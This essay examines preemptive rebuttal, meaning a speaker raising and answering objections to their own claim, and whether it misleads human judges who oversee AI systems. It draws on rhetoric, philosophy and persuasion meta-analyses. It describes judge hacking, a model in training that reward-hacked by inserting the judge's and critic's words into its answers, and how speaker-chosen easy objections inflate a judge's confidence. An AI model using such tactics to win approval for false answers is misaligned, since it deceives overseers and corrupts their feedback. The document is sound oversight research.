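# Preemptive Rebuttal and Whether It Misleads Human Judges

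## What preemptive rebuttal is and when it misleads

Preemptive rebuttal means stating an objection to one's own claim and answering it before an opponent or the judge raises it. Lawyers do it in court, scientists do it in papers, and chatbots do it when they write "you might object that" and then answer the objection. One side chooses the objections and writes the replies, but the argument can look as if someone had tested it from both sides. This is a particular worry when people supervise AI systems by judging their arguments. If that appearance persuades them even when the claim is false, they will approve false answers, and training that rewards their approval will produce more of them.

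### An old device

Greek teachers of rhetoric called preemptive rebuttal procatalepsis ("anticipation") or prolepsis. Burton's entry *procatalepsis* in the online handbook Silva Rhetoricae defines it as "Refuting anticipated objections". Procatalepsis is the clearer name because prolepsis has several other meanings. Walton (2009), in *Rhetoric and Argumentation in the Beginning of the XXIst Century*, lists six, including the figure of speech that treats a future event as if it had already happened.

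Ancient writers openly recommended preemptive rebuttal as a tactic. The *Rhetoric ad Alexandrum*, a Greek handbook of the fourth century BCE that scholars now attribute to Anaximenes of Lampsacus, gives two reasons for raising an opponent's arguments first. The arguments lose their novelty and some of their strength, and the speaker gets the chance to misrepresent them. The Roman teacher Quintilian, in *Institutio Oratoria* (translated 1920), called anticipation "of extraordinary value in pleading", especially in the opening of a speech.

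But Quintilian also warned advocates who speak first against answering objections that nobody has made, because the other side will reply. The opponent can deny ever meaning to say something so foolish, or thank the speaker for the warning. The most damaging retort is that nobody would answer an objection in advance without knowing that it was justified. Every retort he lists depends on the opponent getting a turn to speak. Quintilian made an exception for objections that the other side cannot avoid. A man with stolen goods in his house has to say that he did not know of them, or that someone left them with him or gave them to him, so the accuser may as well deal with all of these at once.

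Preemptive rebuttal is also part of honest argument. Leff (1998), in *Rhetorical Prolepsis And The Dialectical Tier Of Argumentation*, connects it with the philosopher Ralph Johnson's view that an arguer who ignores known objections has not argued rationally. Leff's example is an 1838 speech in which Abraham Lincoln described lynchings in Mississippi and St. Louis, imagined his listeners asking what these had to do with the survival of American institutions, and answered that mob rule would destroy the people's attachment to their government. The question was fair, and Lincoln answered it with a reason. But Leff also notices that Lincoln redescribed the victims as he did so, calling gamblers who had followed a licensed trade "worse than useless". Raising the objection let Lincoln shift the audience's sympathies as well as reason with them.

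In ordinary argument, one person makes a claim, another objects and the first replies. In preemptive rebuttal, as Walton analyses it, one speaker makes all three moves in a single turn. The objection can be implicit. Walton imagines a speaker who cites a climate scientist's doubts about the effect of carbon emissions. To answer a charge of bias before anyone makes it, the speaker mentions in passing that no industry with a financial stake pays for the scientist's research.

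No rule obliges speakers to raise objections to their own arguments, so they choose which ones to raise. *Addressing Anticipated Countermoves As A Form Of Strategic Manoeuvring* (2006) describes how this choice steers a discussion toward the topics the speaker prefers and leaves the opponent to come up with something else. Even an honest speaker will miss some objections. Walton knows of no method for anticipating every objection to an argument, or even all of the most powerful ones.

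### Five versions of one false claim

Take the false claim that a person standing on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. A speaker might argue for it in any of these ways:

- No objection mentioned: "You could see the Great Wall from the Moon. It runs for thousands of kilometres, and nothing else that people have built is so long."
- Strongest objection answered: the same, and then "You may object that the wall is only a few metres wide. But the eye can pick out a long line far thinner than the smallest dot it can see, which is why a distant telephone wire shows against the sky."
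- Weak objection answered: the same opening, and then "You may object that clouds often cover northern China. But the wall is so long that some stretch of it is usually clear."
- Objection dismissed without a reason: the same opening, and then "Some people say that the wall is too narrow to see from there. They are wrong."
- Listener warned: the same opening, and then "People will try to tell you that this is a myth. Be ready for them."

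The reply about the telephone wire deserves the most caution because it relies on a true fact. People can see lines much thinner than the smallest dot they can make out. But the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, and at that distance even a line would have to be hundreds of metres wide to be visible. A listener who does not know the figures cannot tell that the reply falls short. The reply about clouds may well be correct, but it does not address the real difficulty.

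Only the versions that answer an objection with a reason are preemptive rebuttal in the full sense. Persuasion researchers call a message two-sided if it mentions opposing arguments, and refutational if it also answers them. The bare dismissal does not qualify because, as *Addressing Anticipated Countermoves As A Form Of Strategic Manoeuvring* points out, denying a counterargument gives the speaker's own position no support. The warning states no objection at all, but it belongs in the comparison because a listener may grow wary of opponents without hearing any argument against them. Two related techniques are inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened, refuted form of an argument so that they resist the full one later, and stealing thunder, in which a speaker reveals a damaging fact about their own side before the opponent does.

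### Judging answers that one cannot check

AI developers rely on human judgment to tell good answers from bad. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) write in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that human feedback must stay accurate as AI systems reach and pass expert level if it is to keep shaping them. But people who cannot work out an answer themselves have to weigh the system's argument instead. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) warn in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that people bring biases to this task that advanced systems may learn to exploit. Researchers call this failure judge hacking.

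Even on ordinary puzzles, people can fail to tell from an AI assistant's arguments alone whether to trust it. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues wrote 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability. A test group of students averaged 47% correct, slightly worse than guessing. Participants answered the questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, though Jones and colleagues count the two as equally persuasive.

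In training on human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to make the kind of answers people approved more likely. Training on a model judge's feedback replaces the human raters with another AI model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that human labels are expensive and machine labels can be brittle or open to exploitation. Both methods reward approval as an imperfect stand-in for correctness, so they reinforce any habit that raises approval, whether or not it improves the answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a weaker model judge's verdicts, and the trained model began writing the judge's and a critic's words into its answers.

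In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, to a judge who may ask questions but hears no opponent. In 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the adviser argued for the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another. They meant this to imitate the worst case of training on human feedback, in which the raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In a variant called open consultancy, the adviser argues for whichever answer it would itself have given.

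Debate adds an opponent, so two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. In Carro and colleagues' version, each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and both wrote at the same time in each round. Debate can also consist of a proposal and a criticism. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, one player solved a mathematics problem and a critic argued that the solution was wrong. The judge read both and voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder.

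A consultant defending the claim about the Great Wall can talk about clouds and never mention how narrow the wall is, so the judge will consider the width only if they think of it themselves. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to mention it. This advantage depends on the opponent noticing the omission and the judge understanding why it matters. Debates also contain a lot of rebuttal that is not preemptive. In the longer version of the mathematics game, for example, the solver gets another turn to answer the critic, but only after the critic has chosen an objection.

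### Being persuaded and being misled

A speaker persuades a judge by getting the judge to accept a claim, and misleads the judge if the claim is false. The same skill can convince a judge of true or false claims, which is why *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) calls persuasive capacity "dual-use". True claims might be easier to argue for because more and better evidence supports them, but a system that is free to invent facts may not need real ones.

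A study that reports only how many people a technique won over therefore leaves the main question open. What matters is how the technique changes acceptance of true claims and of false claims, taken separately. The following figures are invented for illustration:

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without preemptive rebuttal | 70% | 40% | 65% |
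| With it, if acceptance rises equally | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| With it, if false claims gain more | 72% | 55% | 58.5% |

The judge is right when they accept a true claim or reject a false one. If *p* is the share of claims that are true, accuracy is *p* times the acceptance rate for true claims, plus (1 − *p*) times the rejection rate for false ones. If half the claims are true, and the judge initially accepts 70% of true claims and rejects 60% of false ones, the starting accuracy is 65%.

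If preemptive rebuttal raises the acceptance rates for true and false claims by ten points each, the judge accepts more claims but is no better or worse, on this measure, at telling true from false. Researchers call this ability discrimination. If acceptance rises by fifteen points for false claims and only two for true ones, discrimination has worsened, and this is the clearest sense in which preemptive rebuttal could mislead a judge.

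A general rise in acceptance can still do harm. The judge in the middle row accepts ten more of every hundred false claims, and accuracy holds steady only because the judge also accepts ten more of every hundred true ones. If only one claim in five is true, the same change lowers accuracy from 62% to 56%. And where a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal, as it might in a safety check, the extra approvals can be harmful even when half the claims are true.

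A judge can also have high accuracy while being poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the 2024 open-consultancy experiments, Kenton and colleagues found the judge equally convinced whether the adviser had picked the right answer or the wrong one. The adviser picked the right one on 84% of the questions that came without a source text or image, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 84% on those questions. The judges were AI models, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how people behave. In their later training runs, Kenton and colleagues scored the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes account of right and wrong verdicts on both true and false answers. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. For the three rows of the table, it is about 0.30, 0.31 and 0.18.

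### What a study has to vary

A study bears most directly on whether preemptive rebuttal misleads human judges if it varied both the use of preemptive rebuttal and the truth of the claim, and if its judges were human.

In an ideal experiment, an AI system would argue for a set of true and false claims, with preemptive rebuttals included or left out at random, and people would judge whether each claim is true. The arguments with and without rebuttals would have to be equal in length and evidence, because answering an objection usually adds both. No known experiment does this with people overseeing an AI system.

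Jones and colleagues varied truth and used human judges, but they did not control whether the assistants raised objections to their own answers. It is therefore unclear how much of the 48% came from preemptive rebuttal and how much from fluency, confidence or flattery. Studies that do vary the rebuttal often use opinions or products, which have no answer key, so they can show that people agree more but not whether the extra agreement went to false claims. An experiment with model judges can vary both truth and rebuttal cheaply, but it would not show whether a person would fall for the same argument.

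## What a careful judge should conclude from objections answered in advance

Philosophers have asked how much more confident a careful judge should become in a claim after the speaker raises an objection to it and answers it. They approach the question by reasoning about an ideal listener. Their arguments can show which conclusions would be mistakes, but not how often people make them.

### Warnings about what others will say

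In 2015 the American television commentator Bill O'Reilly told his audience that wages had fallen under President Obama. O'Reilly predicted that Obama would blame the recession he had inherited, but said the real causes were machines replacing workers and the high cost of doing business. He gave no reason to think the recession was not to blame.

The philosopher Endre Begby calls this move evidential preemption. In *Evidential Preemption* (2021), he describes a speaker who makes a claim and warns listeners that they will meet evidence that seems to contradict it. The speaker suggests that this evidence is misleading, or that the claim already takes it into account. His book *Prejudice* gives the pattern as "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p". Of the five arguments about the Great Wall, the bare dismissal and the warning are closest to this pattern. If even a warning can give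 people good reason to discount what they hear later, a reasoned reply should be able to do so too.

Begby gives two arguments, which *Against Evidential Preemption* (Butzer, 2024) quotes at length. The first is that anyone who reasonably takes a speaker's word for p must also trust the speaker to have weighed the evidence about p. The speaker's warning comes from that weighing, so a listener cannot normally accept the claim and reject the warning. The second argument is Bayesian, meaning that it uses the rules of probability for revising beliefs. Surprising evidence tends to change beliefs more than expected evidence does. When opponents say what the speaker predicted, the listener is not surprised and should change their mind very little.

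Begby means this to describe what is reasonable as well as what people do. He writes that when powerful voices use such warnings, the people who end up believing them may have no flaw in their intellectual character. He calls exploitative preemption "epistemic grooming", but he defends honest uses. For example, a patient would be right to listen to a doctor who warns them about a discredited study.

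The Bayesian argument leaves out the update a listener should make when warned that another expert will disagree. Suppose a listener starts at 50% on some claim, and an expert's word raises this to 80%. A second expert, equally reliable and working independently, then denies the claim, which brings the listener back to 50%. Now suppose the first expert had added, "My colleague will tell you otherwise." A listener who believes this prediction already knows that two equally good experts disagree, and should drop to 50% immediately. Begby is right that the colleague's denial should then not change the listener's confidence, but a listener who stays at 80% throughout has failed to account for the disagreement.

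This is Butzer's main objection. The warning changes when the listener should take the disagreement into account, without making it count for less. Belief may still fall a little further when the colleague speaks, because until then the prediction might have been wrong. A warning also gives the listener little information about how good the opposing arguments are. O'Reilly's viewers knew that Obama would mention the recession, but any figures he gave could still have been new to them.

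Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, criticised Begby in 2024 with a case about two experts, Smith and Jones. Each is ready to preempt the other, and a coin toss determines which one the listener meets first. If preemption works as Begby describes, the listener ends up believing whichever expert they met first. Kelly finds this close to absurd. He appeals to the principle that the order in which people get their evidence doesn't affect what they can reasonably believe, though he grants that no version of the principle is beyond dispute.

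In a reply published the same year, Begby concedes the coin-toss case and also concedes that preemption adds nothing if the listener already has evidence that one expert is better than the other. Begby defends a third case, in which the listener has good reason to trust Smith and knows nothing about Jones. Smith then warns the listener that Jones is unreliable. Without that warning, Jones might have seemed credible enough to shake the listener's belief.

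Butzer shares Kelly's verdict but thinks the order of events is a distraction. A speaker could just as well say "others may have told you q, but I say p" after the opponents have spoken. In the case of trusted Smith and unknown Jones, Butzer again holds that learning that an apparently credible person disagrees is a reason for some doubt, perhaps only a little, and that the listener should take it into account immediately.

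That seems right for a bare warning. It is less convincing if Smith tells the listener a specific, relevant fact about Jones, such as that Jones is paid to deny the claim. But then the fact, rather than the warning, justifies discounting Jones, and its value depends on how far the listener can trust Smith.

Butzer shows the role of trust by comparing different speakers. A stranger who says it is 2 PM but warns that others may say 4 PM makes her own answer harder to believe. A passer-by who predicts the arguments for a Supreme Court decision gains no authority when someone else makes them. A constitutional law professor has authority, but she had it before she gave any warning, and her warning is no reason to ignore another professor of equal standing.

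Butzer suspects that speakers use preemption partly to pose as experts who have surveyed all the evidence. But knowing that other people disagree takes no expertise. In consultancy, the single AI adviser may be arguing for the wrong answer, so the judge has little reason to trust it and should not trust it more because it warns about what critics would say.

### The case for answering objections

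The philosopher Ralph Johnson holds that arguers must deal with objections, and he asks for much more than a warning. In his view, an argument has a core of premises and a conclusion, plus a "dialectical tier" in which the arguer replies to objections and rival positions. His example is Thomas Aquinas, who opens his discussion of whether God exists with reasons for thinking the opposite, then gives his own argument, and finally answers the opening reasons. In *More on Arguers and Their Dialectical Obligations*, Johnson (2001) would count it as a weakness if Aquinas had left out a very strong objection.

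Arguers have a duty to give most attention to the objections that could do most damage to their argument. When a writer has too many critics to answer them all, Johnson finds it rationally unsatisfactory to reply only to the objections that are easy to dispose of. Strong criticism helps both sides. It may expose a fault that the arguer can repair, or force the arguer to give up a bad position. If the argument withstands it, everyone has better reason to accept the conclusion.

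Johnson (2007), in *Anticipating Objections as a Way of Coping With Dissensus*, requires the arguer to choose appropriate objections, state them accurately and answer them adequately. In the Great Wall example, the reply about the telephone wire is inadequate, and the reply about clouds answers a poorly chosen objection.

Aikin (2018), in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, explains the duty to answer objections by considering what the listener is justified in believing. New information can defeat the support that a premise gives to a conclusion. Learning that a witness has a motive to lie removes the reason for believing the witness, and a reliable photograph may show that the testimony is false. An adequate reply leaves the listener justified in accepting the conclusion despite the damaging information. Aikin argues that until a listener sees such a reply, it would be irrational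 to accept the conclusion, even if the objection is a bad one.

Jonathan Adler objects to this duty because he thinks it takes arguers too much time and effort, and Amy Ohler finds it irrational to answer criticism that one knows to be misguided. Aikin responds that an argument may be good in itself and still give a particular audience no reason it can recognise. An expert who brushes aside a beginner's question may be right about the subject, but has not yet given the beginner grounds to agree.

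Trudy Govier objects that the duty to answer objections never ends, because every reply is itself an argument that needs replies to the objections against it. Aikin answers that theories of justified belief face the same regress, and that a solution for them should also work for arguments. In practice a speaker has to stop somewhere, and can stop where it is convenient. The speaker who mentions the telephone wire, for example, never addresses the obvious next question of how thick a wire would have to be to be visible from as far away as the Moon.

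Govier suggests a more modest rule, that an arguer should find and address one alternative position, one objection to the conclusion and one objection to the argument. Johnson complains that this rule ignores how strong the objections are. A speaker who only wanted to look thorough could choose three that are easy to answer.

Johnson's theory guides people who want to argue well, but it gives a judge much less help in recognising when someone is only pretending to. Johnson wants good arguments to look rational as well as be rational, a quality he calls "manifest rationality", but a speaker who cares only about approval can imitate the look. When Johnson describes an argument that has met the test of strong criticism, he means objections from other people, so a speaker who writes both the objection and the reply has not put the claim through that test.

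### Choosing an easy opponent

The best-known way to cheat when answering an objection is the straw man fallacy, in which a speaker distorts an opponent's argument and then refutes the distorted version. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, drew attention to another form, in which the speaker picks a relatively weak opponent and so misrepresents how strong the opposition is. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) asks whether teachers do this in their ordinary classes.

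Aikin and Casey (2011), in *Straw Men, Weak Men, and Hollow Men*, distinguish three forms of the straw man fallacy. A straw man distorts a real argument, a weak man selects a poor one, and a hollow man attacks an argument that nobody has made. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) points out that a weak man can describe its target accurately, so checking each sentence for errors would not expose it. For example, someone really might worry that clouds would hide the Great Wall, and the speaker's reply might be true.

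Aikin and Casey allow that each of the three can be harmless. If a listener has asked about clouds, the speaker should answer. The reply misleads when the speaker treats it as having dealt with the case against the claim. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, conclude that the only way to detect a misrepresentation of opponents is to know what an accurate one would be. That is hard for a judge who relies on the speaker to explain the subject.

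Onlookers are the people most likely to fall for a straw man. *Fooling the Victim* (2021) quotes Casey's remark that the tactic "works especially well when the victim is not around to respond". The judge in consultancy is such an onlooker, since no opponent is there to respond. How often straw men fool real listeners is a question for experiments.

### How much an answered objection is worth

How much a satisfactory reply should raise a judge's belief in a claim depends on who picks the objection. Suppose there are 200 claims, half of them true, so a judge who knows nothing else should give each a 50% chance of being true. An independent opponent objects to every claim, the speaker replies, and a claim survives if the reply satisfies the judge. If 90 of the 100 true claims and 30 of the 100 false ones survive, the judge should raise the probability of a surviving claim to 90/120, or 75%.

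If the speakers instead pick the objections, and can always find one they can answer, all 200 claims survive and half of the survivors are false. Survival is then no evidence that a claim is true, so the judge's belief should stay at 50%. A judge who confuses this situation with the previous one will give the claim a 75% chance of being true, which is 25 points too high.

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. When a claim survives an objection, its odds are multiplied by the survival rate of true claims divided by the survival rate of false ones. If an independent opponent chose the objection, the multiplier is 0.9/0.3, or 3, so even odds become three to one. If the objection came from a speaker who can always find an easy one, the multiplier is 1, so the odds stay the same. The table adds two cases in between.

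| Who picks the objection | True claims that survive | False claims that survive | Proper belief after survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable opponent | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| A weak opponent | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| The speaker, who can always find an easy one | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The speaker, who sometimes cannot for false claims | 100% | 80% | 56% |

This mistake can change many decisions. If the judge approves every claim they think is at least 70% likely to be true, they approve 120 claims with the capable opponent, 30 of them false. A judge who gives the speakers' own objections the same weight approves all 200 claims, 100 of them false.

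The error also grows with each objection answered. A judge who starts at 50% and treats three objections chosen by the speaker as independent tests, each multiplying the odds by 3, will reach odds of 27 to 1, or about 96%. If the speaker could have found three easy objections to any claim, true or false, the judge should still be at 50%.

All these numbers are invented. The calculation assumes that the judge has no other evidence about the claim, that speakers with true claims are no more likely than others to offer a rebuttal, and that the opponent chooses objections that threaten false claims more than true ones. The survival rates include the judge's own errors, so some false claims may survive because a bad reply sounded good. The calculation also counts only the fact that the speaker answered an objection. If the reply contains a measurement the judge can check, that measurement is evidence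 no matter who brought it up.

The result changes again if the judge knows the main objection to each claim. Suppose this is the objection the capable opponent would have raised, and speakers answer it whenever they can satisfy the judge. If the speaker answers it, the judge should be 75% confident in the claim, just as if an opponent had raised the objection. If the speaker avoids it, the judge should suspect that no good answer exists. Speakers avoid the objection for only 10 of the 100 true claims but for 70 of the false ones, so the judge's confidence should drop to 10/80, or 12.5%.

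Silence is weaker evidence when speakers have innocent reasons for it, such as a word limit. If half of the speakers who could answer the main objection leave it out, a judge who sees no answer should lower their belief only to about 39%. Economists have modeled such inferences in more detail for speakers who have a stake in the outcome. But a judge can't notice that the main objection is missing without having thought of it, and even a judge who has thought of it may accept a poor answer.

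### What cross-examination adds

In court, the opposing lawyer can ask questions a witness would rather avoid. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026), in *Higher-order evidence and legal cross-examination*, argue that the main purpose of these questions is to produce higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good other evidence is. Their example is someone who expects a sunny day and then finds that their past forecasts were nearly always too optimistic. This gives them a reason to trust today's forecast less, even though they have learned nothing new about today's clouds.

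The same thing happened in a Canadian murder case. David Gillispie testified that shortly before a 1978 shooting in a bar in Port Hope, Ontario, he overheard a remark suggesting that the killers had planned it. Under cross-examination he admitted that he had been very drunk. He had not mentioned the remark in his first statement to the police, and it appeared only in testimony months later. This removed much of the reason to rely on his memory of the remark, though it didn't prove that nobody had made it.

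This kind of attack targets the witness's reliability, not the conclusion. De Benedetto and Peruzzi note that poor lighting would weaken an identification whether it helped the prosecution or the defence. When cross-examination succeeds only in this way, the judge should move back towards the belief the other evidence supports instead of adopting the opposite claim.

De Benedetto and Peruzzi find several ways that questioning can damage testimony. A judge may set the testimony aside, or give it some weight but give more to the reasons for distrusting it. In other cases, the questioning breaks the link between the testimony and the conclusion, or shows that the witness was not competent to report what happened. Some philosophers deny that higher-order evidence should ever overturn a belief that the original evidence supports. De Benedetto and Peruzzi reply that these philosophers must then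 explain why courts rely on a practice that seems designed to let such evidence do so. This gives some reason to doubt the philosophers' view, though a long-established practice can still be a bad one.

Cross-examination can also discredit true testimony. At O. J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995, Detective Mark Fuhrman testified that he had found a bloody glove on Simpson's estate. He denied under oath that he had used racist slurs, but the defence had tapes of him using them. De Benedetto and Peruzzi think that the jury's reasons for distrusting him outweighed its reasons for believing his testimony about the glove. But a witness who lies about one matter may be telling the truth about another, and a judge who forgets this will reject some true claims.

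Preemptive rebuttal can provide higher-order evidence too. By answering objections, a speaker suggests that the argument accounts for the opposing evidence. In cross-examination, however, someone with a reason to find faults chooses the questions, and the witness has to answer. If the questioning would probably have exposed a false claim, surviving it is good evidence for the claim, as is surviving the capable opponent's objection in the table. Surviving a feeble questioner is little better evidence than surviving one's own objections.

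A good questioner often needs information from outside the testimony. After the student Luis Andrés Colmenares died in Bogotá in 2010, a security guard, Wílmer Ayola, claimed to have seen people attack him. The defence produced records showing that Ayola had been on duty that night at a building far from the scene, and pointed to conflicts between his account and security-camera footage. A judge in consultancy can also question the adviser, but without records like these, the judge may have only the adviser's answers to rely on.

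## Studies of messages that answer objections

Psychologists began to test on real audiences in the 1940s whether it helps a speaker to bring up the other side's arguments.

### From a wartime recording to meta-analysis

Early in 1945, the US Army worried that soldiers would expect a quick victory over Japan once Germany surrendered. Army psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield played soldiers one of two recordings, both arguing that the war against Japan would last at least two years after victory in Europe. One gave only reasons to expect a long war, such as the distances across the Pacific. The other also gave reasons to expect a shorter one, such as American naval victories and Japan's shipping losses.

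Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield reported the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). The two recordings worked about equally well on average across the soldiers. The two-sided version worked better among men who had expected a short war, and the one-sided version worked better among men who already expected a long one. Neither recording mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan. The psychologists thought listeners noticed this omission more in the two-sided version, which seemed to cover everything. A speaker who seems to have answered every objection can therefore lose credibility with a listener who knows of another one.

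Japan surrendered in August 1945, about three months after Germany, so both recordings had moved soldiers towards a false belief. The psychologists had no recording that argued for a short war, so they could not compare how well each technique worked for a true forecast and a false one.

Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether one-sided or two-sided messages were more persuasive. Allen (1991), in *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, combined their results and noticed that some of the two-sided messages raised an opposing argument without refuting it. When Allen separated these from the rest, refutational two-sided messages were consistently the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages and then two-sided messages without refutation.

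Allen used the results to test two theories, the elaboration likelihood model and the discounting hypothesis. The first holds that arguments persuade people who are willing and able to think them through, while others rely on simpler cues. From it Allen predicted that the better technique would depend on whether the audience already favoured the speaker's position, as it had in the wartime experiment. The results did not fit that prediction. They fitted the discounting hypothesis better, which holds that listeners give less weight to what a speaker says if the speaker seems biased, but reduce it by less if the speaker admits that there is another side.

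An appearance of fairness can't be the full explanation, though. A speaker who raises an objection and leaves it unanswered looks at least as candid as one who answers it, yet persuades fewer people than one who never brings it up. Part of the effect must come from the reply itself, or at least from the listener's impression that there is one.

In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe published a larger meta-analysis of 107 studies with 20,111 participants. The averages in the table come from O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, and from a later reanalysis of the same data. Each average is a correlation (r), used here to measure the difference in persuasiveness between two messages. Zero means no difference, and a positive number means the two-sided message persuaded more.

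| Message compared with a one-sided one | Studies | Average effect (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, objection answered | 42 | 0.08 |
| Two-sided, objection not answered | 65 | −0.05 |
| All two-sided messages together | 107 | −0.002 |

O'Keefe found an exception in consumer advertising. Advertisers who admitted a drawback without answering it were about as persuasive as those who admitted nothing, and they seemed more credible. This is likely because people expect advertisers to hide a product's faults, so an admission surprises them. The value of raising an objection may therefore depend on how much honesty the audience expected from the speaker.

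### How much difference it makes, and how often

The last row of the table comes from O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*. They reanalysed meta-analyses of 30 choices that a persuader can make, such as telling a story or citing statistics, which together covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The choice between presenting one side and presenting both had the smallest average effect of the 30. But answering objections helped a little in 42 studies and raising them without answering them hurt a little in 65, so the two effects almost exactly cancel out in the average.

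Even the separate effects are small. O'Keefe and Hoeken illustrate a correlation of 0.10 by imagining persuasiveness measured on a scale like the one for IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, the correlation would be a difference of three points. By the same conversion, answering an objection gains about two and a half points, and leaving it unanswered loses one and a half. If half the people who hear a one-sided message agree with it, about 56% of those who hear the refutational version would agree.

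These figures measure the difference in persuasiveness between two messages, not how persuasive either one is. If a fluent speaker convinces nearly everyone with or without a rebuttal, the effect of the rebuttal will be close to zero. A small effect therefore does not show that people resist a one-sided case.

The effects also vary a lot around these averages. Researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval, which gives the plausible range for the average effect. For one-sided against two-sided messages, it runs from −0.035 to 0.030, so the average is almost certainly close to zero. A persuader about to use a particular message needs the prediction interval, which estimates where the effect would fall in 95% of similar future studies. For this comparison, it runs from −0.277 to 0.273. On the IQ-like scale, mentioning the other side in the next message could lower or raise persuasion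 by more than eight points.

The usual formula for a prediction interval shows why the two ranges differ so much. The interval is the average plus or minus *t*√(*τ*² + *SE*²), where *SE* is the uncertainty about the average, *τ* is how much the true effect varies from study to study, and *t* is a multiplier of about 2. The published intervals imply that *SE* is about 0.017 and *τ* about 0.14. More studies would reduce *SE* but not *τ*. After a thousand more experiments, researchers would know the average almost perfectly but still couldn't predict whether mentioning an objection would help or hurt the next message.

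Knowing that a message answers the objection helps predict whether it will persuade better than a one-sided message, but probably not by much. If refutational messages have an average effect of 0.08 and vary as widely as the whole set does, about seven in ten would persuade better than a one-sided message and three in ten would persuade worse. This estimate is rough, since refutational messages on their own may vary somewhat less. But O'Keefe and Hoeken found that specifying the circumstances seldom made any technique dependable. Of the 93 prediction intervals they calculated for studies that shared one feature, such as the type of message or audience, 90 still included both gains and losses. So did 211 of the 214 intervals for studies that shared two features.

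The design of these experiments adds to the uncertainty. Most use a single example of each kind of message, which O'Keefe and Hoeken compare to studying the differences between men and women by measuring one man and one woman. They calculate that a study needs 780 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, but the median study in their collection had 161. The effect of answering an objection is slightly smaller, so by the same calculation a study would need about 1,200 participants, and one with 161 would detect the effect only about one time in six. If studies that found no effect were less likely to be published, the true averages may be even smaller.

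An experiment in which an AI adviser answers one objection to one claim would have the same weakness, because its result would be poor evidence of whether rebuttals help or hurt with other claims. The experiment would need many claims and several rebuttals for each.

### Concessions on an internet forum

Researchers write the messages used in laboratory studies, and may do so less skilfully than people who are trying to win. Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, studied real arguments on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The original poster marks successful replies with a "delta", so researchers can compare them with unsuccessful ones.

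Musi and colleagues looked for concessions, in which a writer grants a point before arguing against the conclusion ("It's true that the wall is narrow, but..."). They found concessions almost equally often in winning and losing arguments, although theorists of argument had long supposed that concessions make a writer more persuasive. They relied partly on human labels and partly on a program that was only moderately accurate at identifying concessions, and its mistakes could have hidden a small difference.

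The finding is compatible with a small and inconsistent effect, but it is not a direct test of preemptive rebuttal. A writer who concedes a point may never answer it, and on this forum the point often comes from the original poster, in which case the writer isn't anticipating it. The concessions also weren't randomly assigned. Writers may concede more when they face a stronger case, which would make concessions look less useful than they are. A delta records that someone changed their mind, whether or not the new opinion was correct.

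### Good arguing and true conclusions

Philosophers of argument say that speakers should answer objections, and O'Keefe points out that, in the meta-analyses, speakers who do so also persuade slightly more people. Three other good habits also make speakers more persuasive: stating their conclusion openly (an average correlation of about 0.10 over 17 studies), naming the sources of their information (0.07 over 13 studies) and spelling out their supporting arguments in full (0.14 over 18 studies). O'Keefe concludes that honest arguers need not expect their honesty to make them less persuasive, but doesn't claim that dishonest tactics never work.

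But a speaker can do all of these things while defending a false claim. O'Keefe counts a refutational message as an attempt to meet the duty to answer objections, and even the inadequate reply about the telephone wire is such an attempt. A meta-analysis that sorts messages by whether they contain a reply groups this inadequate reply with successful ones.

Most of the experiments did not vary whether the claim was true, so the small gain in agreement could have come mostly from true claims or mostly from false ones.

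Studies of how to correct misinformation have the opposite limitation to the wartime experiment, since the speaker is always right. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* reviews such studies, including one in which two-sided corrections worked especially well on people with stronger false beliefs. These people appreciated that the source had acknowledged their view, and they found the source more credible. The review also suggests that listeners may treat a balanced message as a sign that the speaker has thought about the alternatives. That helps a doctor correcting a rumour about vaccines. But someone spreading the rumour could acknowledge the listener's doubts just as politely, and the studies of corrections give no reason to think this would work less well.

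Some evidence suggests that close attention protects people against weak arguments. In many experiments, researchers gave people strong or weak arguments on a topic and varied how much the topic mattered to them personally. Strong arguments persuaded more, and their advantage grew when people had a reason to think carefully. O'Keefe concludes that close attention can hurt a persuader whose arguments are poor. This suggests that a judge who takes the task seriously will catch some bad rebuttals.

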